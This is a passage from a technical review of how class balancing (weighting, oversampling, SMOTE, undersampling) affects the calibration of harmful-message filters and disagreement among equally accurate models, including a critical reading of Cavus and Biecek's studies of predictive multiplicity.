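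Class weighting has nearly the same aim but leaves the data unchanged. Training normally minimises the sum of the losses, where the loss $\ell$ is the penalty for a poor prediction on one example. Class weighting multiplies each loss by a weight $w$ that depends on the label:

$$L(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Giving harmful messages a weight of 99 and harmless ones a weight of 1 produces the same total training loss as adding exactly 98 copies of every harmful message. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) treats reweighting and resampling as two ways to approximate the same reweighted distribution.

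The two methods can still behave differently in a neural network, which learns from small batches. With weighting, batches come from the original data, so only about 28% of 32-message batches contain any harmful message, and each harmful message has a very large effect. With oversampling, the average batch contains 16 harmful messages. Weighting avoids the random draws of oversampling but can make training more sensitive to the order of the data.

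Neither method adds information. Xia and Klusowski (2026) proved in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* that random oversampling does no worse, up to logarithmic factors, than training on $2N_1$ examples from a truly balanced source, where $N_1$ is the number of rare examples. Here $2N_1$ is 2,000 messages, although the oversampled data set has 198,000.

Balancing also changes which models belong to the Rashomon set if the developer measures error on the balanced data. On the original data, a tolerance of half a percentage point admits filters with up to 500 more errors than the reference model, whether misses or false alarms. After balancing, a miss adds 0.05 points of error and a false alarm only about 0.0005, so the same tolerance admits at most 10 extra misses or 990 extra false alarms. The set loses filters that overlook harmful messages and gains filters that flag too many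 messages, so its diversity could rise or fall.

Copying can also encourage memorisation. If three of the harmful messages happen to mention the same street, copying turns them into about 300 examples, and a rule that flags the street name looks well supported. Filters with different random seeds might pick up different accidental rules. *SMOTE*, the 2002 paper that introduced synthetic oversampling, reported a related effect on mammography data, where heavy copying produced much larger decision trees than synthetic examples did.

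If a developer copies examples before setting aside the test data, copies of test messages end up in the training data, and a filter that has memorised them looks accurate. Two filters with equal scores on such a test may therefore not be equally accurate on new messages. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of synthetic oversampling, that 37% of published applications resample the data before splitting it.

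### Interpolating between harmful examples

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new examples between existing ones:

1. Pick a harmful example $x_i$.
2. Find its nearest harmful neighbours, usually five.
3. Choose one of them, $x_j$, at random.
4. Draw a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and place the new example on the line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda\,(x_j-x_i)$$

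Suppose one fraudulent payment was for $200 from an account 10 days old, and its neighbour was for $300 from an account 30 days old. With $\lambda=0.25$, SMOTE creates a fraudulent payment of $225 from an account 15 days old. This record is believable because a value between two amounts or two ages is also a possible amount or age.

Variants of SMOTE change where the new points go. Borderline-SMOTE uses only rare examples near the decision boundary, and ADASYN creates more points where a rare example has many neighbours from the common class. Safe-Level-SMOTE instead favours rare examples whose neighbours are mostly rare. A developer has little basis for choosing between these opposing rules, so the choice of variant is largely arbitrary.

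SMOTE could narrow the Rashomon set by filling gaps between harmful examples, which rules out some models that fit each example separately. But every synthetic point depends on at least two random choices, the neighbour and the position on the line between the original example and that neighbour. Two developers who run SMOTE on the same data with different seeds will have almost no synthetic examples in common.

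The synthetic points may also do little to determine where the boundary lies. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) proved in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that SMOTE, with the usual five neighbours, increasingly produces near-copies of the original examples as the number of originals grows, and that it creates very few points near the edge of the region the rare class occupies. A filter most needs examples at that edge, at least where it lies close to harmless messages.

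### What text pipelines do instead

Interpolation doesn't work directly on text. A language model represents each word or part of a word by an arbitrary number from a fixed list. Averaging entries 4,000 and 6,000 gives entry 5,000, which may be an unrelated word. The main substitutes for SMOTE in text filters are duplicating messages, interpolating between embeddings, and having a language model write new examples.

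An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a message's content. A developer can apply the SMOTE formula to the embeddings of two harmful messages and train the last layer of a filter on the new embedding this produces. The new embedding is labeled "harmful", but nobody can read it to check the label, and it may not correspond to any message. If one of the original messages is a threat and the other is medical misinformation, a point halfway between them may not represent anything harmful.

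Embeddings also have far more dimensions than most tables. In Xia and Klusowski's error bound, SMOTE has an extra term proportional to $N_1^{-1/d}$, where $N_1$ is the number of harmful examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 harmful examples, this factor is 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.50 in ten and 0.99 in 768, a common size for embeddings. Adding examples therefore barely shrinks the term in 768 dimensions. This is an upper bound, and embeddings may vary mainly along a few directions, so SMOTE's actual error may be smaller. In the researchers' simulations with logistic regression, SMOTE almost always had a larger excess error than plain copying, and the gap grew with the dimension.

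The remaining option is to give a language model a definition of harm and some real examples, have it write variations, and add them to the training data after checking their labels. ToxiGen shows that machine-generated examples can be subtle, but they also reflect the generator's biases about what harm looks like. If the generator refuses to write the most dangerous requests, those stay rare in the training data. If it writes the harmful examples while people wrote the harmless ones, a filter can do well in training by detecting the generator's style rather than harm.

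Xia and Klusowski's theory also covers this case because it allows any generator. Synthetic examples add an error term that depends on the total variation distance between the synthetic and real harmful messages, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of messages. Generating ten times as many examples does not reduce that distance. Filters trained with different generators could therefore be equally accurate on a shared test set but disagree about types of harm that only one generator covered. Filters trained with the same generator might agree more often, partly because they make the same mistakes.

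### Discarding harmless examples

Random undersampling keeps all 1,000 harmful messages and a random 1,000 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Training takes much less compute, but 98% of the data is discarded. Two samples drawn independently by different developers will have only about ten harmless messages in common on average.

Undersampling is the clearest way resampling could increase disagreement. A model trained on less data varies more from one sample to the next, and here the samples differ in their harmless messages, which make up almost all the traffic. One developer's sample may include several jokes about killing houseplants while another's includes none. If the developers share one fixed sample instead, their filters all depend on which messages that sample happens to include.

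Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a developer can choose examples by a fixed rule rather than at random. This can reduce variance, but it introduces bias if the rule is related to some property of the examples. A safer rule keeps the share of certain features constant, such as the proportion of messages in each language.

Near Miss undersamples in a deliberately biased way, keeping the harmless examples closest to harmful ones, by some measure of distance, and discarding the rest. It would probably keep a question about how to kill a computer process and discard one about the weather. The method has no random draw that could vary between runs, and the examples it keeps may constrain the boundary more tightly. But almost nothing constrains the filter far from the boundary, so two filters may treat ordinary messages differently. For text, the selection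 also depends on which embedding model is used to measure distance.

### How the class ratio shifts the scores

The effect of random resampling on an ideal filter's scores follows from Bayes' theorem. Write $\pi$ for the prevalence in the original training data. The odds that a message $x$ is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

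The first factor on the right compares how common the message is among harmful and among harmless messages. Random copying or discarding leaves this factor alone, on average, because it ignores what the messages contain. Only the second factor changes. If $\pi'$ is the new prevalence, then

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Raising the prevalence from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by $1/(1/99)$, or 99. A message with a true 2% chance of being harmful has odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 2.02, which is a probability of $2.02/3.02$, or about 67%. A filter with a threshold of one half would now flag this message, even though it has a 98% chance of being harmless.

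| True chance of harm | Score after balancing to 10% | Score after balancing to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.5% | 5.2% | 33.2% |
| 1% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 91.7% | 99.0% |

To reverse the shift, divide the odds by the same multiplier $m$. For a score $p_s$ from the balanced filter, the corrected probability is

$$p=\frac{p_s}{p_s+m\,(1-p_s)}$$

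With $m=99$, a score of 66.9% converts back to a 2% chance that the content is harmful. If the prevalence in live traffic differs from that in the original training data, the developer should use the live figure. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the multiplier is 199, and the same score means a chance of about 1%. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi) derives the same pair of formulas for undersampling.

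Elkan shows that changing the class ratio is equivalent to changing the relative penalties for misses and false alarms. If correct decisions carry no penalty, flagging a message with a 1% chance of being harmful makes sense only when a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the share of harmful messages in the training data from 1% to 50% therefore builds in this ratio, even if nobody chose it. Elkan recommends training on the original data and setting the threshold from the actual penalties.

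In theory, the shift never reorders messages, but a real filter has to estimate the scores from limited data. In the table, balancing spreads out low scores, widening the gap between 0.5% and 1% to almost 17 percentage points. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that this can improve the ranking of such messages if the gap grows by more than the noise in the scores. In one simulation with 5% rare examples, full undersampling raised the scores' rank correlation with the true probabilities from 0.298 to 0.749 on the 89% of test points that met this condition. Fewer points met it in a second task with 25% rare examples. The benefit should disappear for a model whose noise is about constant on the log-odds scale, because balancing then stretches the noise as much as the gap.

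### Where the correction fails

The derivation assumes that the developer picks examples without regard to their content. Near Miss violates this assumption, so no single multiplier can correct the scores of a filter trained with it. Synthetic examples also violate it unless the generator reproduces real harmful messages exactly. Even after random resampling, errors in the filter's estimates carry over into the corrected scores.

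In earlier medical research, resampling did more than shift the predictions. In 2022, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reported that resampling made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome without ranking patients any better. Resampling also worsened the calibration slope, which measures whether the predicted log-odds are spread too widely or too narrowly. Multiplying all the odds by 99 would not change that slope, so the worsening must have another cause, most likely overfitting.

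Later evidence mostly suggests that oversampling worsens calibration. Intharah and colleagues found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling, nearly all in health care. Nine found worse calibration, four found no harm and one had mixed results.

A developer can also learn a correction from held-out data instead of calculating it. Platt scaling turns scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression does so by fitting a rising step function. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), one recalibration step of this kind returned the calibration of tree ensembles to about its original level. Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration did not always work. Neither technique can restore information lost when the developer discarded examples.

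### Weights can fade in deep networks

There is reason to doubt that neural networks will show the full odds shift. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough training most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did not. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached broadly the same conclusion.

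*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why the effect of weighting fades in networks that can separate their training data. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training mostly increases its confidence. The weights then have little effect, because the network doesn't have to misclassify examples of one class to get the other right.

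The retrained ToxiGen filters fitted nearly all their training data, so text filters can come close to this condition. A filter trained briefly may show most of the expected shift and one trained for longer much less, so the length of training would affect how readily a filter flags messages, even with the same example weights. The argument should also apply to exact copies, which change the training loss in the same way. It doesn't apply to undersampling, which removes examples that would constrain the boundary throughout training.

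### Does elaborate oversampling beat weighting?

Intharah and colleagues found that 68 of 69 papers proposing a new oversampling method ranked it best overall. But about half of the 71 empirical studies they examined chose settings using results on the evaluation data, which favours whichever method the researchers tuned most.

Independent tests are generally less favourable. Intharah and colleagues describe the largest, which compared 85 oversamplers on 104 data sets. Oversampling clearly helped. With a support vector machine, SMOTE raised the average area under the ROC curve from 0.857 to 0.900. The best of the more elaborate variants beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009, depending on the classifier. The test left out the strongest tabular models, class weighting and tuned thresholds, so it could not show whether simpler remedies would have done as well.

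Yadav and Vijay (2025), in *Certified Interpolation Oversampling*, did include class weighting in their comparison, and they fixed their data sets, measures and statistical tests before seeing any results. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve on 37 small data sets for some of the methods they compared. This area is higher when a model ranks rare examples above common ones. SMOTE-ENN is SMOTE followed by a cleaning step.

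| Method | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.693 | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| Class weighting | 0.693 | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| Random oversampling | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| SMOTE | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| SMOTE-ENN | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.703 | 0.702 |

No elaborate method, including the paper's own, consistently beat class weighting, random oversampling or doing nothing. Gradient boosting gained 0.015 with either random oversampling or SMOTE, so these results don't rule out a benefit for some models.

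Much of SMOTE's apparent advantage comes from the choice of measure. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on the G-mean, which combines the recall of both classes at a fixed threshold. It won only 34.3% of comparisons on the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. With random forests and gradient boosting, class weights did about as well as SMOTE, and tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE by about 0.04 on the G-mean.

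Weighting was also more reliable than SMOTE in a test with rarer cases. In *Resampling strategies for machine learning-based effort overrun risk detection*, Catana and Florescu (2026) tried to predict which software tasks would run far over their estimates, which happened in only 96 of 4,329. When the models used only information available at the start of a task, SMOTE gave worse results than no resampling on measures that penalised misses more than false alarms.

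There is a theoretical argument for rebalancing during training instead of correcting the scores afterwards. Xia and Klusowski's bound on the error typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\pi N_1}$ for corrected scores and like $1/\sqrt{N_1}$ for rebalancing. At a prevalence $\pi$ of 1%, the first rate is ten times the second. Like their result on SMOTE, this compares bounds, not actual errors. They also point out that correction is much easier for text, because it needs no synthetic messages.

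For a safety filter, weighting and a tuned threshold look like the better starting point. They perform about as well as SMOTE on tabular data and add no random or synthetic examples. But Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusion to such data. For deep networks, they describe work on images in which the network first learned its features from data with the natural class ratio. The researchers then retrained only the final classifier on balanced examples, which worked better than balancing from the start. A developer could try the same with a text filter.

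### Filtering variables and filtering examples

"Filtering" has two meanings in this literature. Variable filtering removes columns from a table, such as a customer's age. Example filtering removes rows, such as messages with doubtful labels.

Cavus and Biecek (2024) use "filtering" in the first sense in *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, which is a different paper from their study of balancing methods. They apply two tests to each variable. One checks whether the variable correlates with the label, and the other, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether its values are distributed differently in the two classes. Because running many tests produces some false positives, they adjust the results with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Their text describes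 the correlation test as removing variables that are highly correlated, but their formulas test correlation with the label.

Removing variables could narrow the Rashomon set, since models have fewer variables from which to build competing explanations. But testing variables one at a time can discard those that matter only in combination. For example, the word "process" may be a weak sign of harm by itself, but it changes the meaning of "kill". A filter built on a language model takes whole messages as input rather than a table of named variables, so findings about variable filtering are hard to apply to it.

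Example filtering is much closer to what developers of text filters do, but its effects depend on which examples they remove. Removing duplicates limits memorisation, but doing so after random oversampling undoes the oversampling. Removing mislabelled examples should help filters agree, because different models may otherwise fit different errors. This reasoning does not extend to ambiguous examples.

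Suppose a single number from 0 to 10 describes how threatening a message sounds. Annotators agree that everything below 4 is harmless and everything above 6 is harmful. Between 4 and 6 there are 100 evenly spread messages, and the chance that an annotator calls one harmful rises steadily from 0 to 1. A filter that flags everything above 5 will contradict about 25 of these 100 labels. Moving the cutoff to either 4.2 or 5.8 raises that to about 41. The disputed messages therefore give a reason to prefer the cutoff at 5.

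If the developer removes those 100 messages, all three filters fit the remaining data perfectly, yet the filters with cuts at 4.2 and 5.8 disagree on 80 of the removed messages. If the developer removes ambiguous messages from the test data too, measured accuracy rises and the test no longer shows the disagreement, but users will still send such messages.

Keeping disputed examples also has a drawback, because chance affects their labels. If there are only a few, chance could move the best cutoff a long way. The case for keeping them is strongest when there are many, or when several people have labelled each one.

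The comparison by Yadav and Vijay provides some indirect evidence. SMOTE-ENN's cleaning step deletes examples whose nearest neighbours have the other label, and many of these lie in ambiguous regions. Across the four classifiers, SMOTE-ENN scored 0.013 to 0.029 below plain SMOTE on ranking quality and placed last or second to last of eleven methods. SMOTE-Tomek, which deletes only examples in closely matched pairs with opposite labels, scored about the same as SMOTE. Aggressive cleaning seems to have removed useful information about the rare class. These results come from small tables and do not show how much the cleaned models disagreed with one another.

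## What did the experiments on balancing and disagreement find?

Only two studies, both released by Cavus and Biecek in 2024, appear to have directly measured whether balancing makes equally good models disagree more. They concluded that every balancing method they tried increased disagreement. Their models were tree-based classifiers trained on tabular data, so the results apply to text filters only by analogy. Some of their other claims, including one that filtering reduces disagreement, don't match their statistics.

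### Twenty tables and ten balancing methods

In May 2024, Cavus and Biecek compared random oversampling, SMOTE, random undersampling and Near Miss on 20 public data sets covering subjects such as software defects, customer churn, wine quality and mammography. In December 2024, they extended the comparison to 21 data sets and added six variants of SMOTE, for a total of ten methods.

The data sets have between 1.54 and 129.53 common examples for every rare one, so the rare class makes up between 39% and 0.8% of the data. The median share is about 10%, which is close to the 8.1% of Jigsaw comments that are toxic but far above the 0.5% in the earlier traffic example. Only one data set, spambase, is about messages. It describes emails by their word frequencies and is the most balanced.

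Both studies followed the same procedure:

1. Balance the training data and leave the test data in their original proportions.
2. Give the training data to forester, an automated tool that trains tree-based models. It tried ten random settings and then ran five rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings.
3. Take the best model as the reference and keep every model within a tolerance of 0.05.
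4. Calculate the discrepancy and obscurity of this Rashomon set.
5. Compare the results with those for models trained on the unbalanced data.

All the models in a set were apparently trained on the same resampled data, so the disagreement within a set comes from differences in model type and settings. It doesn't include the variation that a new random resample for each model would add.

### Disagreement rose after balancing

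The December study compared the unbalanced data and the ten balancing methods with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the values from all groups together and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. With eleven groups, the test statistic would average about 10 if balancing made no difference. It was 43.98 for discrepancy and 113.30 for obscurity (p < 0.0001 for both). In follow-up pairwise comparisons, the unbalanced data differed significantly from every balancing method.

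The May study reached the same conclusion with its four methods. Its plots show a clear rise in obscurity but only a small shift in discrepancy. This is consistent with the December study, where the test statistic was larger for obscurity than for discrepancy.

These statistics measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the increase. The December paper gives approximate medians for the size. Cavus and Biecek single out ANSMOTE, a variant of SMOTE that adapts the choice of neighbours to each example. With ANSMOTE, median discrepancy rose from about 0.4 to 0.6 and median obscurity from about 0.1 to 0.2. On 1,000 inputs, the competing model that differed most from the reference would contradict it on about 600 instead of 400, and an average competing model would contradict it on about 200 instead of 100.

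The table sets the figures for other methods beside the gain in ranking quality, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Training data | Gain in AUC | Discrepancy | Obscurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | – | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| SMOTE | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ADASYN | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Random undersampling | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Near Miss | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Near Miss and random undersampling produced some of the highest disagreement and almost no gain in ranking quality, as one would expect from methods that discard most of the common class. These two methods and two of the SMOTE variants increased disagreement without a statistically significant gain in AUC.

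SMOTE seems to offer a much better trade-off, but its gain of 0.10 is surprisingly large. SMOTE raised the average AUC of support vector machines by only 0.043 in the comparison of 85 oversamplers that Intharah and colleagues describe, and it slightly lowered the ranking quality of random forests in tests by Yadav and Vijay. Forester's short search may have produced weak models on the unbalanced data, which would leave more room for improvement.

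The table also contradicts the main conclusion. It shows lower obscurity for SMOTE and ADASYN than for the unbalanced data, although the paper says that every method raised it. Cavus and Biecek call the SMOTE figures "moderate increases", so its obscurity of 0.05 could be an addition to the original 0.1. But then the discrepancy of 0.5 would also be an addition, for a total of 0.9, and the paper's conclusion describes SMOTE as keeping discrepancy around 0.5. Elsewhere the paper puts SMOTE's obscurity at around 0.1. The significance tests support a general rise in disagreement, but it is unclear how large the rise was for SMOTE and whether its obscurity rose or fell.

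### Were the models equally good?

If two models have a discrepancy of 0.4, they disagree on 40% of inputs. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so at least one must be wrong on at least 20% of inputs. A model that always predicted the common class would make fewer errors than that on 16 of the 21 data sets, because the rare class makes up less than 20% of their examples. At a discrepancy of 0.6, at least one model must be wrong on at least 30% of inputs, and always predicting the common class would be more accurate on 17 of the 21 data sets.

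Many of the Rashomon sets must therefore have contained models with poor plain accuracy. This can happen if the tolerance applies to AUC, which Cavus and Biecek use to report performance. AUC depends only on how a model ranks inputs, so two models can have the same AUC while one flags 5% of inputs and the other 50%. Some of the measured disagreement may come from such differences in how many inputs the models flag.

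The smallest classes also made it hard to tell good models from bad ones. The most imbalanced data set, abalone_19, has 32 rare examples out of 4,177. A test set made from a fifth of the data would contain about six of them. Moving one of those six from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would change its AUC by 0.17, more than three times the tolerance.

Discrepancy could also have risen simply because the set grew, if balancing allowed more models into it. The May paper defines set size as a measure of the Rashomon effect, but neither study compares it across balancing methods. Obscurity depends much less on set size. Under the formula in these papers, which counts the reference model as a member, growth from 5 to 20 models would raise obscurity by only 19%, but it doubled with ANSMOTE. Since the evidence was strongest for obscurity, set size probably doesn't explain the main result.

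Neither study reports how much these figures vary between repeated runs on the same data, so there is no baseline like the one from the retrained toxicity filters. The large number of data sets partly compensates for this, because random variation between runs would be unlikely to favour the unbalanced data so consistently.

### Partial balancing

The May study tested whether partial balancing increases disagreement less than full balancing does. It left between 1 and 1.25 common examples for every rare one, in steps of 0.05, and compared the six ratios with a Friedman test, which ranks the options within matched groups so that differences between groups don't obscure the comparison. The p-values were 0.2337 for obscurity, 0.1091 for discrepancy and 0.5870 for a measure of how models rank variables by importance. Cavus and Biecek concluded that partial balancing doesn't solve the problem.

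The experiments covered only a narrow range of ratios. With 1.25 common examples for each rare one, the rare class still makes up 44% of the training data, compared with 50% after full balancing. In the abalone_19 dataset, going to 50% multiplies the odds of the rare class by about 130, and going to 44% multiplies them by about 104. Because these changes are so close, it is not surprising that they gave similar results.

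The upper limit of 1.25 was reasonable to test because it came from an earlier proposal for partial resampling. But a developer of a safety filter might raise the share of harmful examples from 1% to 5% or 10%. The experiment provides no evidence about changes that large, and its non-significant result over a narrow range doesn't show that the ratio is irrelevant.

### Does data complexity predict disagreement?

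The December study also looked for properties of a data set that could warn a developer about disagreement before training. It calculated 17 measures of data complexity and correlated each with obscurity and discrepancy across the data sets. Three measures of linearity had the strongest correlations with obscurity:

- L1, which adds up how far misclassified examples lie from a linear boundary, had a correlation of 0.767.
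- L2, the error rate of a linear classifier, had a correlation of 0.754.
- L3, the error rate of a linear classifier on new points interpolated between existing ones, had a correlation of 0.740.

Their correlations with discrepancy were weaker, at 0.56 to 0.58. With 34 correlations in total, a few would look significant by chance. Only the three correlations between linearity and obscurity remain significant at a stricter threshold, the usual 5% divided by 34.

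The linearity measures may mostly reflect how common the rare class is, so the results may not show that models disagree more on problems that a straight line can't solve. On abalone_19, the linear classifier has an error rate of 0.75%, and the rare class makes up 0.77% of the data. The data set counts as one of the simplest, even though a classifier that never predicts the rare class would do about as well as the linear one.

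The same pattern holds across all 21 data sets. The rank correlation between L2 and the share of rare examples, calculated from the values in the paper's appendix, is 0.74. Without one data set on faults in steel plates, whose classes a linear classifier separates perfectly, it rises to 0.96, which means L2 puts the other 20 in almost the same order as that share does.

Disagreement as a share of all inputs also tends to fall as the rare class gets smaller, because good models agree on most of the common examples. This could produce the correlation even if linearity had no effect of its own. A developer who used L2 as a warning sign would then get the most reassuring values for the rarest kinds of harm. A fairer test would correlate complexity with disagreement among the rare examples only, or compare data sets with similar prevalence.

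Cavus and Biecek also sorted the data sets into three groups by complexity and concluded that the effect of balancing depends heavily on it. The tests they report don't show this. Disagreement differed between the groups, with p-values of 0.013 for obscurity and 0.0011 for discrepancy, which means only that some data sets produce more disagreement than others. Their blocked test for an interaction between complexity and balancing gave p-values of about 0.72 for both measures.

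### The claim that filtering reduces disagreement

The December paper recommends variable filtering as a remedy. That method removes input variables rather than training examples, so even a clear success would be little evidence of whether removing duplicate or ambiguous messages from a text filter's training data helps.

The paper's descriptions of its plots do suggest that filtering helps. For DBSMOTE, a variant that accounts for the local density of rare examples, filtering with the Wilcoxon test lowered discrepancy from 0.5 to 0.3 and obscurity from 0.15 to 0.1. Cavus and Biecek conclude that filtering "proved instrumental in reducing predictive multiplicity".

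The tests don't support this. A direct comparison of no filtering, correlation filtering and Wilcoxon filtering gave a p-value of 0.779 for obscurity and 0.879 for discrepancy. Differences at least this large would be common even if filtering had no effect.

They then compared the three options within each balancing method using a Friedman test, which found a significant difference in obscurity (p = 0.010) but not in discrepancy. The test doesn't show which option is higher, but Cavus and Biecek read the result as an increase in obscurity, which conflicts with their recommendation. Later in the paper, they again describe higher disagreement after filtering, with a discrepancy of 0.7 for one variant of SMOTE after Wilcoxon filtering.

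The results may be weak because filtering often had little to remove. Seven of the 20 data sets listed in the May study have at most eight variables. The mammography data have six variables and more than 11,000 examples, so even a weakly informative variable could pass a significance test. If all six passed, the filtered and unfiltered data would be identical. The paper doesn't report how many variables each filter removed, which makes the results harder to interpret. As they stand, they give a developer no good reason to expect variable filtering to reduce disagreement.

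### Errors in the papers

Several other passages contradict the statistics beside them. Most look like editing mistakes, but one affects a conclusion.

The revised May paper says that the Kruskal-Wallis tests found "no statistical differences" because the p-values were below 0.05. A p-value below 0.05 normally indicates a difference, and the rest of the paragraph treats the differences as real. The earlier version by Cavus and Biecek has the correct wording, so the error was introduced during revision. The revised paper also describes its partial balancing results as significant, then calls them not significant two sentences later.

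The earlier version reports a rise in "ambiguity", which may mislead readers who compare it with the revision. It gives the standard formula, which counts an input if any model's prediction differs from the reference, but its worked example averages over models, a measure the revision renamed obscurity. The study is therefore evidence that average disagreement rose, not that more inputs had at least one model that differed from the reference.

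The error that affects a conclusion is in the test of variable importance. The May study tested whether balancing changes the order of variables by importance in a model, and found no significant effect. The measure was supposed to be the largest difference in order between the reference model and any competitor, but the formula takes the maximum of Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and lower when they differ. It therefore picks out the most similar competitor. If the reference counts as a member of its own set, as the paper's definition implies, the result is always 1. Unless the software used a different formula, the lack of a significant effect shows little about whether balancing changes which variables models rely on.

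The December paper reports 10 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.1152 for its test of whether filtering changes AUC. That p-value matches 2 degrees of freedom, the correct number for three filtering options. With 10, it would be about 0.93. The paper also reports 10 degrees of freedom for a similar test of balancing, but the p-value of 0.0044 matches 7, as if the test had compared eight methods instead of eleven. Correcting these mismatches does not change whether either result is significant.

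The two papers also give different sizes for some data sets. The May paper lists 4,601 examples for spambase, while the December paper lists 1,055 for spambase and 4,601 for a data set on speed dating. The complexity values in the December appendix fit the May figure for spambase, so the rows in the December table were most likely mixed up.

None of these errors overturns the main result, which is supported by large test statistics in one study and a similar finding in the other. But they make the smaller claims less trustworthy, especially those that depend on a single approximate median.

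### Hidden disagreement after fairness corrections

Corrections other than balancing can also increase disagreement. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied methods that make a classifier treat two groups of people more equally, usually by aiming for similar recall and similar false positive rates in both groups.

One of their data sets covers students who took Brazil's college entrance exam. The researchers trained ten models to predict humanities results, changing only the random seed, and then applied several fairness methods to each. The average gap between the groups' error rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

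Two of the fairness methods made individual scores more consistent across seeds for the half of the students whose scores were most stable, but much less consistent for the other half. In the paper's opening example, about half of the students got the same prediction whatever the seed, while for 20% the prediction was "comparable to a coin flip".

This comparison has an advantage over the balancing studies because the researchers measured disagreement between seeds both before and after the correction. Some fairness methods output only 0 or 1, which makes scores vary more between models even if nothing else changes. To account for this, Long and colleagues also converted the original models' scores to 0 or 1 in the conference version, *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*. In the largest group of affected students, the original models had agreed perfectly, but after the correction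 the scores had a typical standard deviation of about 0.15, an increase that converting scores to labels can't explain.

Adding a fairness requirement can increase disagreement, even though it rules out some models. Long and colleagues explain this with a classifier that has a single cutoff. Without the requirement, a cutoff of 0 is more accurate than any other, but the gap between the groups is 0.15. If the developer allows a gap of at most 0.1, that cutoff is ruled out, and two others tie as the most accurate. These two are equally fair, but they give opposite predictions to some people near the boundary.

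This explanation doesn't fully apply to balancing, because giving more weight to rare examples moves the best cutoff in one direction and doesn't necessarily create a tie. The study is stronger evidence that summary figures can hide a change in disagreement than it is for any particular cause.

The effect also depended on the method. Models corrected with a technique called Leveraging agreed on 90% of the students. For the method the researchers examined most closely, averaging 30 models returned the variation in scores to its original level and kept the gain in fairness. Balancing methods might differ as much, which is another reason to test each one separately.

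### Has anyone replicated the result?

No direct replication from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The nearest later work is *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2025), which describes the May study as the most closely related empirical work. It examined two other choices in data preparation: which examples to label and how to fill in missing values. In one data set on income, changing how missing values were filled in moved disagreement from 14% to 24%. This supports the idea that data preparation can affect disagreement, but the study did not test balancing.

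Researchers usually expect more disagreement when the two classes overlap more. Ganesh and colleagues show theoretically that the opposite can happen when models trained on different versions of the data must all meet the same fixed limit on loss, because greater overlap makes models less accurate and fewer of them meet the limit.

Suppose the best model has an error rate of 3% with one version of the data and 6% with another. If models qualify when their error rate is within two percentage points of the best model's, the limits are 5% and 8%, so qualifying models trained on the second version can disagree more. With a shared limit of 5%, no model trained on the second version would qualify.

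Cavus and Biecek used a limit that moves with the best model. If it applied to AUC, it became stricter after balancing, because most methods raised AUC. A shared limit would then have admitted more of the balanced models, so the moving limit probably didn't create the increase. The theory doesn't settle the matter, because the proof covers only data sets that have the same size and class proportions and differ in one example, and balancing changes the proportions.

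The choice of software may also matter. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets. H2O produced fewer good models, but they had higher ambiguity and discrepancy at every tolerance. Having fewer models can't explain this, because adding models to a set never lowers either measure. H2O's best models also had higher average recall than AutoGluon's (0.74 against 0.56) and lower precision (0.66 against 0.79), so the tools seem to differ in how readily their models flag an input.

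Cavus and Biecek used only forester, so another tool could have given quite different levels of disagreement. Repeating the December study with AutoGluon and H2O would be an easy way to find out whether the choice of tool also changes the gap between balanced and unbalanced data.

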